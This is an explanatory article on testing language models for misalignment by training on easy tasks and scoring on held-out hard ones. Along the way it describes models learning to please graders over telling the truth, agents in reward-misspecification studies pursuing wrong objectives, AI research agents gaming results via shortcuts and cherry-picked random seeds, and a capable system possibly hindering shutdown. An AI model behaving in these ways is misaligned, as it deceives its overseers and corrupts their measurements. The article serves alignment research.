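# Testing for misalignment by training models on easy tasks and measuring them on harder ones

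## What the test asks and where the idea came from

Easy-to-hard testing is a way to look for misalignment in AI models. Researchers train a model to behave as intended on tasks that people can check. They then measure it on harder tasks whose answers they know but kept out of training. If the model can do the harder tasks but stops giving truthful or intended answers, the training may have taught it something other than what the researchers meant. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021.

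People cannot reliably grade a model's work on every task. Almost anyone can tell whether a model has answered a primary-school science question correctly, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal et al., 2024) cites evidence that people who have a physics doctorate, or are studying for one, can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specific physics problems wrong, even though the problems have objective answers. Some of the work that developers want to hand over to AI is even harder to grade. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. If nobody can grade such work reliably, developers cannot confidently train a model on it directly, and the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from what it learned on other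 tasks.

A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts those weights using examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pre-training from fine-tuning. Pre-training is the first and most costly stage, in which a model learns patterns from large amounts of data. Fine-tuning later adapts the model to a task or makes it more useful in general. It may use questions paired with good answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the developers reward the desirable ones. Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not used in training, and easy-to-hard generalisation is how well behaviour learned only on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

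The same report's glossary defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that go against human intentions or values. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as harmful outputs that arise for "intrinsic reasons that the designer/user would not endorse". The reasons matter for testing because a mistaken answer and a misaligned one can be word for word the same. If a model recommends the wrong dose of a drug because it never learned the pharmacology, it has made a mistake. It is misaligned if it could have given the right dose but gave the wrong one because its training rewarded agreement with the user.

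Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems in a way that keeps working as they become more capable than their supervisors. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists easy-to-hard generalisation as one approach to scalable oversight, but Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as alternatives. In their usage, scalable oversight means improving the grading of hard tasks, for instance by breaking them into pieces that people can check. The alternative is to train on easier tasks and rely on the model to generalise, and an easy-to-hard test checks how well training on easier tasks carries over to harder ones.

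### Hard to do and hard to check

A task is hard to do if few people or models can produce a good answer, and hard to check if people cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Tasks that are hard to do are often hard to check, but not always. Proving a precisely stated theorem can be extremely difficult, yet a sound proof checker can determine whether the proof is valid. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats this as an exceptional case, in which the grading criterion coincides with what people want. A task can also be easy to do but hard to check. A model that has read a lot of French may easily tell a sad sentence from an angry one, but a grader who speaks only English cannot check its answer.

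A task can have vague criteria and still be easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues point out that it is hard to specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can easily tell whether it is one. They are concerned with tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because trainers will reward wrong answers on those tasks without noticing.

Hase and colleagues define data as easy or hard by people's ability to label it correctly. A question may be hard because only specialists can answer it, or because people take longer to answer it or feel less sure of the result. Equally qualified people may also disagree about the answer while agreeing that there is one, or experts may know a dependable method that is expensive or noisy, such as running a scientific experiment. In practice, researchers use what their datasets record, such as a question's school grade or the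 number of reasoning steps in its solution. These measures reflect how hard a question is to answer at least as much as how hard the answer is to check, so a college-level question is only a rough stand-in for work that nobody can grade.

The test needs a stand-in for tasks people cannot check, because nobody can directly measure generalisation to a task if nobody can evaluate performance on it. In the test, an easy task is one on which the trainers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so they use it for training. A hard task is one they hold out of training to represent work people cannot check. The experimenters know the answers to the hard tasks but use them only for scoring.

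### Failures of ability and failures of motive

When a model does well on the easy tasks and badly on the hard ones, it may be unable to do the hard ones, which is an ability failure. Or it may be able to give the intended answer, but its training has led it to give another, which is a motive failure. "Motive" here means whatever rule the model learned to follow in training, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings.

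The distinction draws heavily on Vladimir Mikulik's 2019 note *2-D Robustness*. Researchers usually treated robustness as one quantity, how well a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. Mikulik suggested splitting it into two, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". If a system's capabilities do not carry over to new conditions, it just breaks, but if they carry over and its objective does not, it will competently achieve the wrong thing. Mikulik thought the second failure was generally more dangerous, because a capable enough agent might hinder attempts to shut it down. On this view, more robustness is not always better, since people might prefer a system that gets thoroughly confused. Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later gave what they describe as the first explicit empirical demonstrations of this failure, with agents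 that kept their capabilities in new conditions but pursued the wrong objective.

Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes. One reader who commented on the note explained part of the difficulty. If you assume that a poor planner with the right goal plans perfectly, its behaviour will appear to serve a different goal. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether the goal or the planning is at fault, but the reader added that researchers often have other information and can fine-tune or prompt a system to find out whether it has the ability. The reader also suggested that ability failures might disappear as models grow, while alignment failures get worse. This is a reason to run the test on a model sequence, a series of increasingly capable models that all go through the same training.

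### Christiano's proposal

Christiano's idea for the experiment came from a puzzle about translation. In *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, from 2020, he imagined a model that learns from plenty of English and Klingon text, with no translations between them and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both languages, so in some sense it has what it needs to explain a Klingon phrase in English. Yet human raters cannot train it to do so, because they cannot judge which of two explanations is better. If one model translates "qapla" as "great success" and another as "minor success", the evidence is spread across many phrases that also need interpreting. More knowledgeable raters would only postpone the problem, since Christiano expected models to eventually generate knowledge that no human has.

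Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, posted on 1 July 2021, turned the puzzle into an experiment researchers could run. It replaced Klingon with French, for which bilingual graders are easy to find.

The experiment starts from a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, that has learned to predict sentences in both English and French without a large collection of translations. The experimenters want it to answer questions in English about French sentences, and they sort the questions into a few categories. Some concern grammar (why would a certain verb form be an error here?), some the literal meaning of an expression, and some the tone, such as whether the speaker seems angry or sad. Now they pretend to be less knowledgeable than they are. They suppose that the trainers can look up grammar in a textbook and words in a dictionary, but cannot assess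 tone beyond the literal meaning of the words. So they fine-tune the model on grammar and definitions only. Christiano drew the situation as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this information to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| The model answers questions about it accurately | trained | trained | held out |

Training covers five cells, and the experiment tests whether the model also learns the sixth without being trained on it. The top row makes this question interesting because tone helps to predict the next word, so a model that predicts French well already uses information about tone. It is unclear whether the model will report that information when asked. Christiano credited this view of generalisation to a talk by John Schulman, who had suggested that generalisation may be more likely when it amounts to filling in a missing cell.

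At the end, bilingual speakers evaluate the answers about tone. They would learn little from comparing the scores for tone and grammar, since the categories may differ in difficulty. Christiano preferred to compare two models on the same category, one trained with that category included and one trained without it.

The columns can also be languages, genres or reading levels instead of kinds of knowledge. The trainers could supervise questions about German and Spanish and test on French, or supervise fiction and news articles and test on informal dialogue. They could also supervise sentences at first-grade to eighth-grade reading levels (roughly ages six to fourteen) and test on sentences at college level. Reading levels run from easy to hard, so this last version is an easy-to-hard test. By 2024 there was already a literature on such tests. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), for example,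 describes a setting in which people supervise strong models on easy tasks and evaluate them on hard ones, though its experiments concern correct solutions more than honest reporting.

Christiano deliberately gave his grid few columns, because the situation he cared about involves only a few kinds of question. A researcher could easily build a version with a thousand categories, and machine learning generalises best from a large number of varied examples, but that version would not resemble the real problem. He divided real questions into those people can answer quickly, those they can answer with careful thought, those on which careful people err but a really thorough analysis catches the mistakes, and those people never get right. There are three jumps from one kind to the next, and nobody can grade the answers after the last jump. An experiment with three to five categories imitates this.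 He also suggested varying the number of categories, and checking whether more diverse questions within the eighth-grade column make the step to college level more likely to succeed.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have since developed a theory that also treats alignment as generalisation, from the requirements used in training to requirements the system has not encountered. They prove how many new requirements an evaluator must sample to estimate the difference in loss between the two sets. Their simplest method needs about 3,500 to estimate it within 0.1 with 95% confidence, when losses range from 0 to 1. It also assumes that the evaluator draws the new requirements at random from the population of interest. An easy-to-hard test has only a handful of levels, and the experimenters choose the held-out ones because they are harder, so its results carry no comparable statistical guarantee about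 the next level up.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories would not be enough for the third, and put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50% even if the model were also trained to give plausible and coherent answers. He also worried that honest answers about French resemble text already in the pre-training data, so he suggested trying other domains, such as Go, where a model would play the game and answer questions about whether a group of stones is alive.

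### The instrumental policy

Christiano had in mind a particular failure, which he had described a month earlier in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose a developer trains an AI to make money and also to answer questions about the world, but trains it to answer only questions that people can reliably answer themselves. The hope is that the AI will learn to report what it has worked out, even on other questions. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, it should mention the merger when asked. Christiano called this the intended policy, where a policy is a rule the model uses to get from a question to an answer.

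The model could also fit the same training by learning to give whatever answer scores well with the people training it, for example by predicting what a human would say. Under this instrumental policy, the model tells people what they want to hear. For a question *x*, let *t*(*x*) be the most accurate answer the model could give and *h*(*x*) the answer its human graders would mark highest. The intended policy outputs *t*(*x*), and the instrumental policy outputs *h*(*x*). On training questions that both the model and the graders get right, *t*(*x*) and *h*(*x*) are the same. Both policies therefore have the same training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) on these questions, and adding more of them won't distinguish the policies. The policies give different answers only on questions that the graders get wrong or don't know how to answer.

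So the outcome depends on which rule the training process finds first or most easily. Christiano gave two reasons to fear that it would be the instrumental one. First, training data contain mistakes, and if the mistakes are predictable, a model that reproduces them gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly. Second, a model that already predicts human behaviour for its main task can reuse that machinery, whereas honest reporting may require new machinery to translate its internal information into ordinary language. But honest reporting might be simple and natural to learn. It also takes less computation than working out the truth and then working out what the graders would like to hear.

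Christiano had the impression that many of the machine-learning researchers who were optimistic about alignment expected sufficiently smart models to generalise in the intended way, and that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. An experiment could change minds in both groups, though people dispute how much a negative result would prove. He did not expect the instrumental policy, a habit of pleasing the grader, to show up in systems like GPT-3, where he thought more mundane failures would come first. But he expected simple forms of it to arise well before deceptive alignment, which, unlike the instrumental policy, requires a model to behave well in training as part of a longer plan.

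### Two neighbouring experiments

Ordinary robustness tests also measure a model under conditions that differ from training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a cow detector that was trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields and may fail to recognise a cow standing on sand because it relied on the background. If the score falls, the tester learns that the detector is unreliable on sand, but has no particular reason to think it could have recognised the cow. In the French experiment, the researchers choose a model that already has the ability, and its success in predicting French text is evidence of this that doesn't depend on its answers. Christiano assumed that the model still handles the new domain and asked whether the machinery for reporting what it "knows" carries over too. Without independent evidence of the ability, an easy-to-hard test only measures robustness to harder questions.

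Weak-to-strong experiments are more closely related. Researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and see whether it surpasses its teacher. In the best-known case, which Anthropic describes, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 under the supervision of the much weaker GPT-2. The labels cover the tasks that the researchers care about, but some are wrong, so the strong model may learn to imitate the mistakes. Easy-to-hard training uses correct labels and confines them to easy tasks. This difference matters for the instrumental policy because flawed labels reward a model for reproducing its supervisor's errors. With correct labels on easy tasks, the fine-tuning data favors neither honesty nor pleasing the grader, so the experimenter can see which one the model adopts.

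### The test, step by step

1. **Choose the tasks.** The experimenters collect tasks with known answers and sort them into difficulty levels by a stated measure. They assign the lower levels to training and set the upper ones aside for scoring.
2. **Choose the models.** They take a model sequence, ideally from one family, and look for evidence that each model has the ability the hard tasks require.
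3. **Train.** They fine-tune each model on the easy tasks alone. For comparison they keep one copy without this training and train another on correctly labelled hard tasks.
4. **Score.** All the copies attempt the hard tasks. The copy without easy-task training sets the floor and the copy that trained on hard tasks sets the ceiling. The experimenters then work out how much of the distance between them easy training covered, which is the supervision gap recovered.
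5. **Find the cause.** Where a model falls short, they ask whether it lacked the ability or followed some other rule. Wrong answers that match what a poorly informed grader would have believed point to the instrumental policy; scattered errors suggest that the task was too hard.
6. **Judge.** They decide how far the result supports a claim about work that people cannot check at all, given how closely the held-out tasks resemble it.

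## Choosing the difficulty levels, the models and the training

Researchers who build an easy-to-hard test have to decide which tasks are easy and which are hard, and the available measures often disagree. Hase and colleagues compared seven measures on four sets of questions. Six reflect human ideas of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking a question requires, the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how low a probability models assign to the right answer after training on similar questions. Models scored lower on harder questions by every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly, so switching from one to another changes which questions count as hard.

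### Ways to rank tasks

| Measure | Where it comes from | What it can confuse with difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| School grade | The age group the question's authors had in mind | How late a curriculum reaches the topic |
| Expert rating | A specialist's judgement, for example from 1 to 3 | What people find hard, which models may not |
| Number of reasoning steps | A worked solution written by a person | Length, when each step is trivial |
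| Length of a reference model's reasoning | The text a chosen model writes before it answers | Wordiness and chance detours |
| Proof depth | The layers of rules between the given facts and the conclusion | The amount of material to search |
| Item response difficulty | The pattern of right and wrong answers from many models | Mistakes in the answer key |

Sorting exam questions by school grade level takes no extra labeling, because the questions already come with one. Hase and colleagues used American science questions for grades three to eight, and counted grades three to five as easy and grade eight as hard. But a higher grade level may not mean a harder question. Schools may teach a topic late simply because other topics come first, and a model that has read the textbooks may only need to recall a fact.

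An expert can correct for this by rating each question, but experts are expensive. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) instead asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, and turned many such comparisons into a ranking. The ranking agreed fairly well with human difficulty labels for mathematics, but less well for some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

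The number of reasoning steps is a useful measure of difficulty for some kinds of problem but not others. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared human measures of difficulty with a score based on the answers of thousands of models. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, questions with more steps tended to be harder for models (the rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). On MATH, a set of competition problems, there was almost no correlation (−0.08). This is probably because each extra step in a word problem is another chance to make an arithmetic mistake, whereas a competition problem can have a short solution that is hard to find.

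Researchers can also estimate how hard a question is from how much a model reasons before answering it. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) grouped questions by how much reasoning Qwen3 32B wrote. Smaller models also reasoned for longer on the questions where Qwen3 32B wrote more, and accuracy on those questions was lower. But the length varies between attempts at the same question. When they split each question's attempts into a shorter and a longer half, the two halves were about equally accurate. The length of a single attempt is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and it is better to average over many. It is also better to measure difficulty with a model from outside the sequence being tested. Otherwise, questions on which one of the tested models happens to get stuck will be grouped as hard for that reason.

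Proof depth is the cleanest of these measures, because experimenters can generate tasks at whatever depth they want. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, and the task is to decide whether a given conclusion follows from them. The proofs are two or three levels deep. For every puzzle whose conclusion follows, they made a twin by changing one item in one rule so that the conclusion no longer follows. Both versions have the same length and the same number of facts and rules, so these features don't reveal the answer. Comparisons across depths still need care, because the model that started reinforcement learning on the deeper puzzles had also been fine-tuned for longer.

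### The item response formula

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Kordi and colleagues treated language models as the students. In the simplest version of the theory, the Rasch model, each model has an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

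*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *β*)))

A model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question with difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain which models got which questions right. If every model has answered every question, this gives essentially the same order of difficulty as ranking questions by the share of models that got them wrong. The theory adds more when different models have answered different questions, because it accounts for each model's ability.

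Kordi and colleagues collected models' answers to six sets of questions from a public leaderboard, with 4,354 to 5,870 models per set. They sorted the questions in each set into ten difficulty levels of equal size. To check the levels, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used to rank the questions, and found that accuracy fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest.

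Difficulty estimates are less certain than ability estimates. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applied item response theory to AI models that mark students' answers. In a test of how well the method recovers known values, the correlation was at least 0.998 for the graders' ability but about 0.90 for the difficulty of the answers. Thousands of models should give a firmer estimate than a few graders, but a question near the border between two levels may still be misclassified. Leaving a gap between easy and hard tasks makes such errors less harmful. For the measures without natural categories, Hase and colleagues put the cut-offs at the 30th and 70th percentiles and left out the middle.

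If a question's answer key is wrong, the best models will appear to answer it incorrectly, and the formula will assign it a high difficulty. The hardest level can therefore contain faulty questions as well as difficult ones.

The main weakness of item response difficulty for a test of alignment is that it doesn't measure how hard tasks are for people. Kordi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want to know what is hard for models. But an easy-to-hard test depends on which tasks people can check, and some tasks that are hard for models, such as counting, are easy for people. Experimenters should therefore use a measure of human difficulty to decide which tasks the trainers may use. The item response score is still useful for checking whether the held-out levels are also harder for the models.

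### Several levels of the same kind of task

An experiment with only an easy and a hard group can show that performance fell, but not at what difficulty. Burns and colleagues ran a small easy-to-hard test on chess puzzles from a website that rates them on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. A puzzle gains points when a player fails to solve it and loses points when a player succeeds. The researchers trained models on puzzles below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, and counted those above 2000 as hard. On the hard puzzles, the trained models did no better than untrained copies, and sometimes slightly worse. But the easy training often helped on puzzles with ratings in between, up to about 1500 or higher, which the results on hard puzzles alone would not have shown.

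Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit of training shrinks as the gap in difficulty between training and test tasks grows, and they argue that sorting tasks into only two or three levels can hide this. But the supply of hard tasks limits how many levels a researcher can use. Hase and colleagues' experiments, for example, include 1,143 high-school science questions but only 603 at college level. Dividing the college questions into five levels would leave about 120 in each, to be split between training and scoring.

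The levels should differ in difficulty and in as little else as possible. The chess puzzles meet this condition well, since every puzzle has the same format and asks for the best move. Their ratings are an imperfect measure of difficulty, though, because a rating covers the whole puzzle and the models only had to find the first move. Hase and colleagues' widest gap, from third-grade science to college questions, is harder to interpret. The two sets of questions come from different exams and cover different subjects, so a model could do badly on the college questions because of their subject matter rather than their difficulty.

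Format can also make generalization look better than it is, if easy training helps only by showing the model how to lay out an answer. Hase and colleagues tested this by giving models trivial examples in the right format. Accuracy still varied with the difficulty of the examples, so learning the format couldn't explain the whole benefit.

Models may also find ways to score well without doing the task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked models to judge whether computer programs were correct, and tested them on harder programming problems than those used in training. They included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level, so that a model couldn't learn that solutions to hard problems are usually wrong and guess from the difficulty alone. AI agents that were looking for better training methods still found shortcuts.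 They worked out which model had written each program, and which models' programs were more often correct. For the mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often the right one. Such crude rules are worth trying on a set of tasks before training anything, because a task that can be solved with them is a poor test of ability or honesty.

### Where the held-out answers come from

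Experimenters need experts' answers to score the hard tasks, and experts make mistakes. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts get 89.8% of the questions right on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and at most 72% on difficult graduate-level science questions. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, because its correct answers to those questions will count as failures. Experimenters can ask two or more experts to answer each question independently and remove the questions they can't agree on.

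Experimenters can avoid this problem on some tasks by starting with a known answer. Bottman and Oblomkov took working Python functions and changed each one in a single place, keeping only changes that made the function fail a hidden test. They therefore knew which functions were faulty without asking an expert. A model that calls a function faulty has to supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks whether the original function gives a different result on that input.

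To recognise the instrumental policy, experimenters have to collect a second answer to each question, the one that a less knowledgeable grader would believe. They also need to know that the model hasn't already seen the answers. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their test questions were in the models' pre-training data, so the models may have remembered some answers instead of working them out. They recommend using private questions or questions collected after the model's training data ends.

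### Why one model is not enough

If a model is too weak to do the hard tasks, its failure on them is no evidence about its motives. A strong model may pass the test, but a more capable one could behave differently. An early study of reinforcement learning shows that such a change can be abrupt.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. For each setting they defined a true reward, which described what they wanted. They trained the agents on flawed versions of these rewards, nine in total across the settings. They varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude and measured how well each agent did on the true reward.

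In one case the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The researchers wanted to keep the average journey time short, but the flawed reward favoured a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. This let the motorway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never joined the motorway.

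The true reward fell as capability increased in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five the fall was sudden. The results from the smaller networks gave little warning. Pan and colleagues concluded that extending a trend from existing models is not enough to catch every failure of this kind. The true reward could fall even when the flawed reward was positively correlated with it, as it was in most cases, although the motorway example was an exception.

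These agents were small by today's standards and were not language models. Their reward was flawed throughout training, whereas an easy-to-hard test uses correct answers on the easy tasks. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a language model would behave, but it does suggest testing many model sizes that are fairly close together. For one part of their work, Pan and colleagues used 23 agents of various sizes trained on the motorway task with this reward. A researcher with only four models could miss the size at which behaviour changes, or stop just before it.

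Later work has shown that size is only part of the explanation. Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions at least 30 times and separated their errors into bias, the tendency to give the same wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the errors stayed as random as before or became more random, though this trend was noisy.

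This result may be compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that large agents pursued the wrong objective very consistently. Hägele and colleagues believe that their own tasks had no serious flaw in the reward, and they expect bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with models of a few billion parameters, a shift towards dishonest answers depended on the model's success rate and on what was rewarded, not on size alone. Experimenters should therefore record each model's success rate on the hard tasks as well as its size.

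### Strong models with weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, first released in 2023, used a series of models from the GPT-4 family. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. The weak models represented people who have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

They trained each weak supervisor on correct answers before it labelled examples for a stronger model. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and called its score the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling that the strong model covered despite its flawed labels:

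PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the strong model reaches 70% with weak labels, the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

The strong models nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and more than 40% with supervisors nearer in strength to the student. Results were worst for predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer, where the strong models usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training that rewarded the strong model for keeping to its own confident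 answers. This raised the typical PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest.

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the strong model would copy its supervisor's mistakes. It copied some, but larger models copied fewer. That is encouraging for anyone worried about the instrumental policy, but the researchers warned against relying on it. The experiment may make the problem look easier than it is, because future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people think, whereas GPT-4 had no special practice in predicting GPT-2.

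A later study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), tested what happens when the supervisor labels examples that differ from its training data. The strong model ended up worse than its weak supervisor with 11 of 19 kinds of damage to images. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) used a different training method and found larger gains when the weak and strong models were closer in size.

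Wen and colleagues showed that a low PGR can reflect a lack of good methods. They chose a weak model with 0.5 billion parameters and a strong one with 4 billion because the gap between them was large and the weak one still did better than chance. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting people's preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods had scored 0.78 on the small models, but when the researchers applied it to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the margin of error. Researchers therefore have to repeat a good result from small models on large ones before relying on it.

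The baseline has changed too. PGR compares the strong model with its weaker supervisor, but the strong model might have done better than the supervisor without any fine-tuning. In the chess experiment, models with very weak supervisors sometimes scored lower than copies of themselves that had not been fine-tuned. Hase and colleagues therefore use the copy without fine-tuning as the floor in their measure, the supervision gap recovered.

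### Ways of training the model

Prompting is the way to "train" a model on easy tasks that takes the least compute. The experimenter puts a few solved examples before the question (Hase and colleagues used eight or ten), and the model's weights stay the same. This shows how readily the model uses an ability it already has. Burns and colleagues found that five correct examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning for their largest models, but they suspect that similar questions in the pre-training data help prompting more than fine-tuning. Prompting can't show what habits a model would pick up if training changed its weights, which is the main concern in a test for misalignment.

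A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Hase and colleagues trained theirs by presenting the model with a question and each possible answer in turn, and learning weights that gave the correct answer the highest score. A probe can find information that the model doesn't report, so it helps separate ability failures from motive failures. If a probe trained on easy tasks finds the right answer to a hard one while the model gives a wrong answer, the model probably had the information it needed. Bottman and Oblomkov used a probe to check whether models that had stopped answering honestly still represented the truth.

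A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it can detect only information stored in a simple form. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues' probes reached 72% accuracy when trained on correct answers, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on the same answers. After they fine-tuned the model on a weaker model's flawed labels, a new probe trained on correct answers reached 78%. Fine-tuning can therefore make information easier to detect, so experimenters should probe the model both before and after.

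Christiano proposed fine-tuning on written answers, which is the most direct way to see what a model learns from easy tasks. Hase and colleagues trained a small set of added weights, while Kordi and colleagues trained all the weights. The amount of training also matters. Some of Burns and colleagues' models improved at first and then got worse as they began to fit their supervisors' mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. Correct labels remove this danger, but saving copies of the model during training and testing each one is still useful, because an earlier copy may succeed where the final one fails.

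A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model. Testing one shows whether the ability to judge answers carries over from easy tasks to hard ones, even if the ability to produce them does not. Kordi and colleagues cite evidence from 2024 that reward models can generalise to harder tasks when models fine-tuned to write answers may not. But doing well on a fixed set of answers doesn't show that a reward model is safe to train against, because the model in training will produce many new answers, and some may get a high score without being good. Burns and colleagues measured only how well their reward models predicted people's choices and left training against them for later research.

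Reinforcement learning includes that step. Bottman and Oblomkov had the model produce eight answers to each question and reinforced those that earned more reward than the average of the eight. This method can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated, good or bad, so it is the best way to find out whether a reward teaches a model to mislead its graders. Its results can also vary widely between runs. In one of their settings, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that gave the honest verdict on between 20% and 47% of the puzzles where dishonesty would have earned more reward.

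Fine-tuning is probably the best choice for a first test of whether honesty carries over from easy tasks to harder ones, with prompting and probes as quick checks on the model's ability. Reinforcement learning is worth testing separately because developers use it on real models, and a model that stays honest after fine-tuning may not stay honest after being rewarded for its own answers.

### Control runs and the size of the experiment

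Comparisons between trained models are informative only if the experimenters also run suitable controls:

- The untrained copy, which sets the floor, answers the hard tasks with instructions but no solved examples.
- For the copy that sets the ceiling, the experimenters have to divide the hard tasks into one part for training it and another for scoring every copy.
- Every copy gets the same amount of training data. Hase and colleagues used 160 examples each for their probes and fine-tuned models, because using more would have left too few hard questions for scoring.
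- Each training run is repeated with several random seeds, which change such things as the choice of examples. Hase and colleagues used five seeds and Kordi and colleagues only one.
- A copy that gets trivially simple examples in the right format shows how much of the benefit comes from the format.

Experimenters should choose the seeds in advance and report all of them. Wen and colleagues' AI agents could submit as many results as they liked, and raised their scores by trying different seeds and keeping the lucky ones. Burns and colleagues took a related precaution. They developed their methods without GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks, so they could test the finished methods on a model and tasks they hadn't tuned them for.

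Suppose a researcher has four models, five difficulty levels and three seeds. Training every model on each level separately takes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 runs. Adding an untrained copy of each model makes 64 models to test, and scoring them all on five levels gives 320 results. This design provides a ceiling at every level, because some copies of each model were trained at that level. Adding a second training method, such as reinforcement learning, doubles the training runs to 120.

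A full grid of the seven models, ten levels and six sets of questions that Kordi and colleagues used needs 420 training runs per seed. Someone with a small budget could train only on the lowest and highest levels, which takes 24 runs for four models and three seeds. This gives a ceiling for the highest level only, but testing on all five levels would still show where performance starts to fall.

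## Scoring the hard tasks

A score on the hard tasks is difficult to interpret by itself. A model that gets 67% of them right after training on easy tasks may be doing as well as it can, or it may be capable of much more. To find out which, Hase and colleagues compare three copies of the model on the same hard tasks and calculate the supervision gap recovered:

Supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

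The floor is the score of the copy without easy-task training, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correctly labelled hard tasks. A ratio of 0 means that easy-task training left the score unchanged, and 1 means that it worked as well as training on the hard tasks. The ratio falls below 0 if easy-task training lowers the score, and it exceeds 1 if easy-task training helps more than training on the hard tasks.

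Here is an invented example with three models of increasing size. The scores are percentages of hard tasks answered correctly.

| Model | Floor | Easy-trained score | Ceiling | Supervision gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 | 52 | 55 | 7 / 10 = 0.7 |
| Middle | 50 | 64 | 70 | 14 / 20 = 0.7 |
| Large | 55 | 67 | 85 | 12 / 30 = 0.4 |

The easy-trained score rises with model size, from 52 to 64 to 67, but the large model ends up further below its ceiling than the small one. The large model reaches 85% when it trains on hard tasks, so easy training leaves it 18 points short and covers only 12 of the 30 points between its floor and ceiling. The small model ends up 3 points short. Looking only at accuracy would therefore give the misleading impression that easy training works better on larger models.

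A falling ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove a motive failure. Easy training adds 12 points to the large model and 14 to the middle one, so the ratio falls mainly because the gap between floor and ceiling grows from 20 points to 30. The large model may have had abilities that easy training failed to bring out, or it may have learned something new from the hard tasks.

### When the floor and ceiling are close

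The ratio becomes unstable when the gap between floor and ceiling is small. In the example, an error of one point in the easy-trained score changes the ratio by about 0.03 for the large model and 0.1 for the small one. If the floor were 50 and the ceiling 52, easy-trained scores of 50, 51 and 52 would give ratios of 0, 0.5 and 1.

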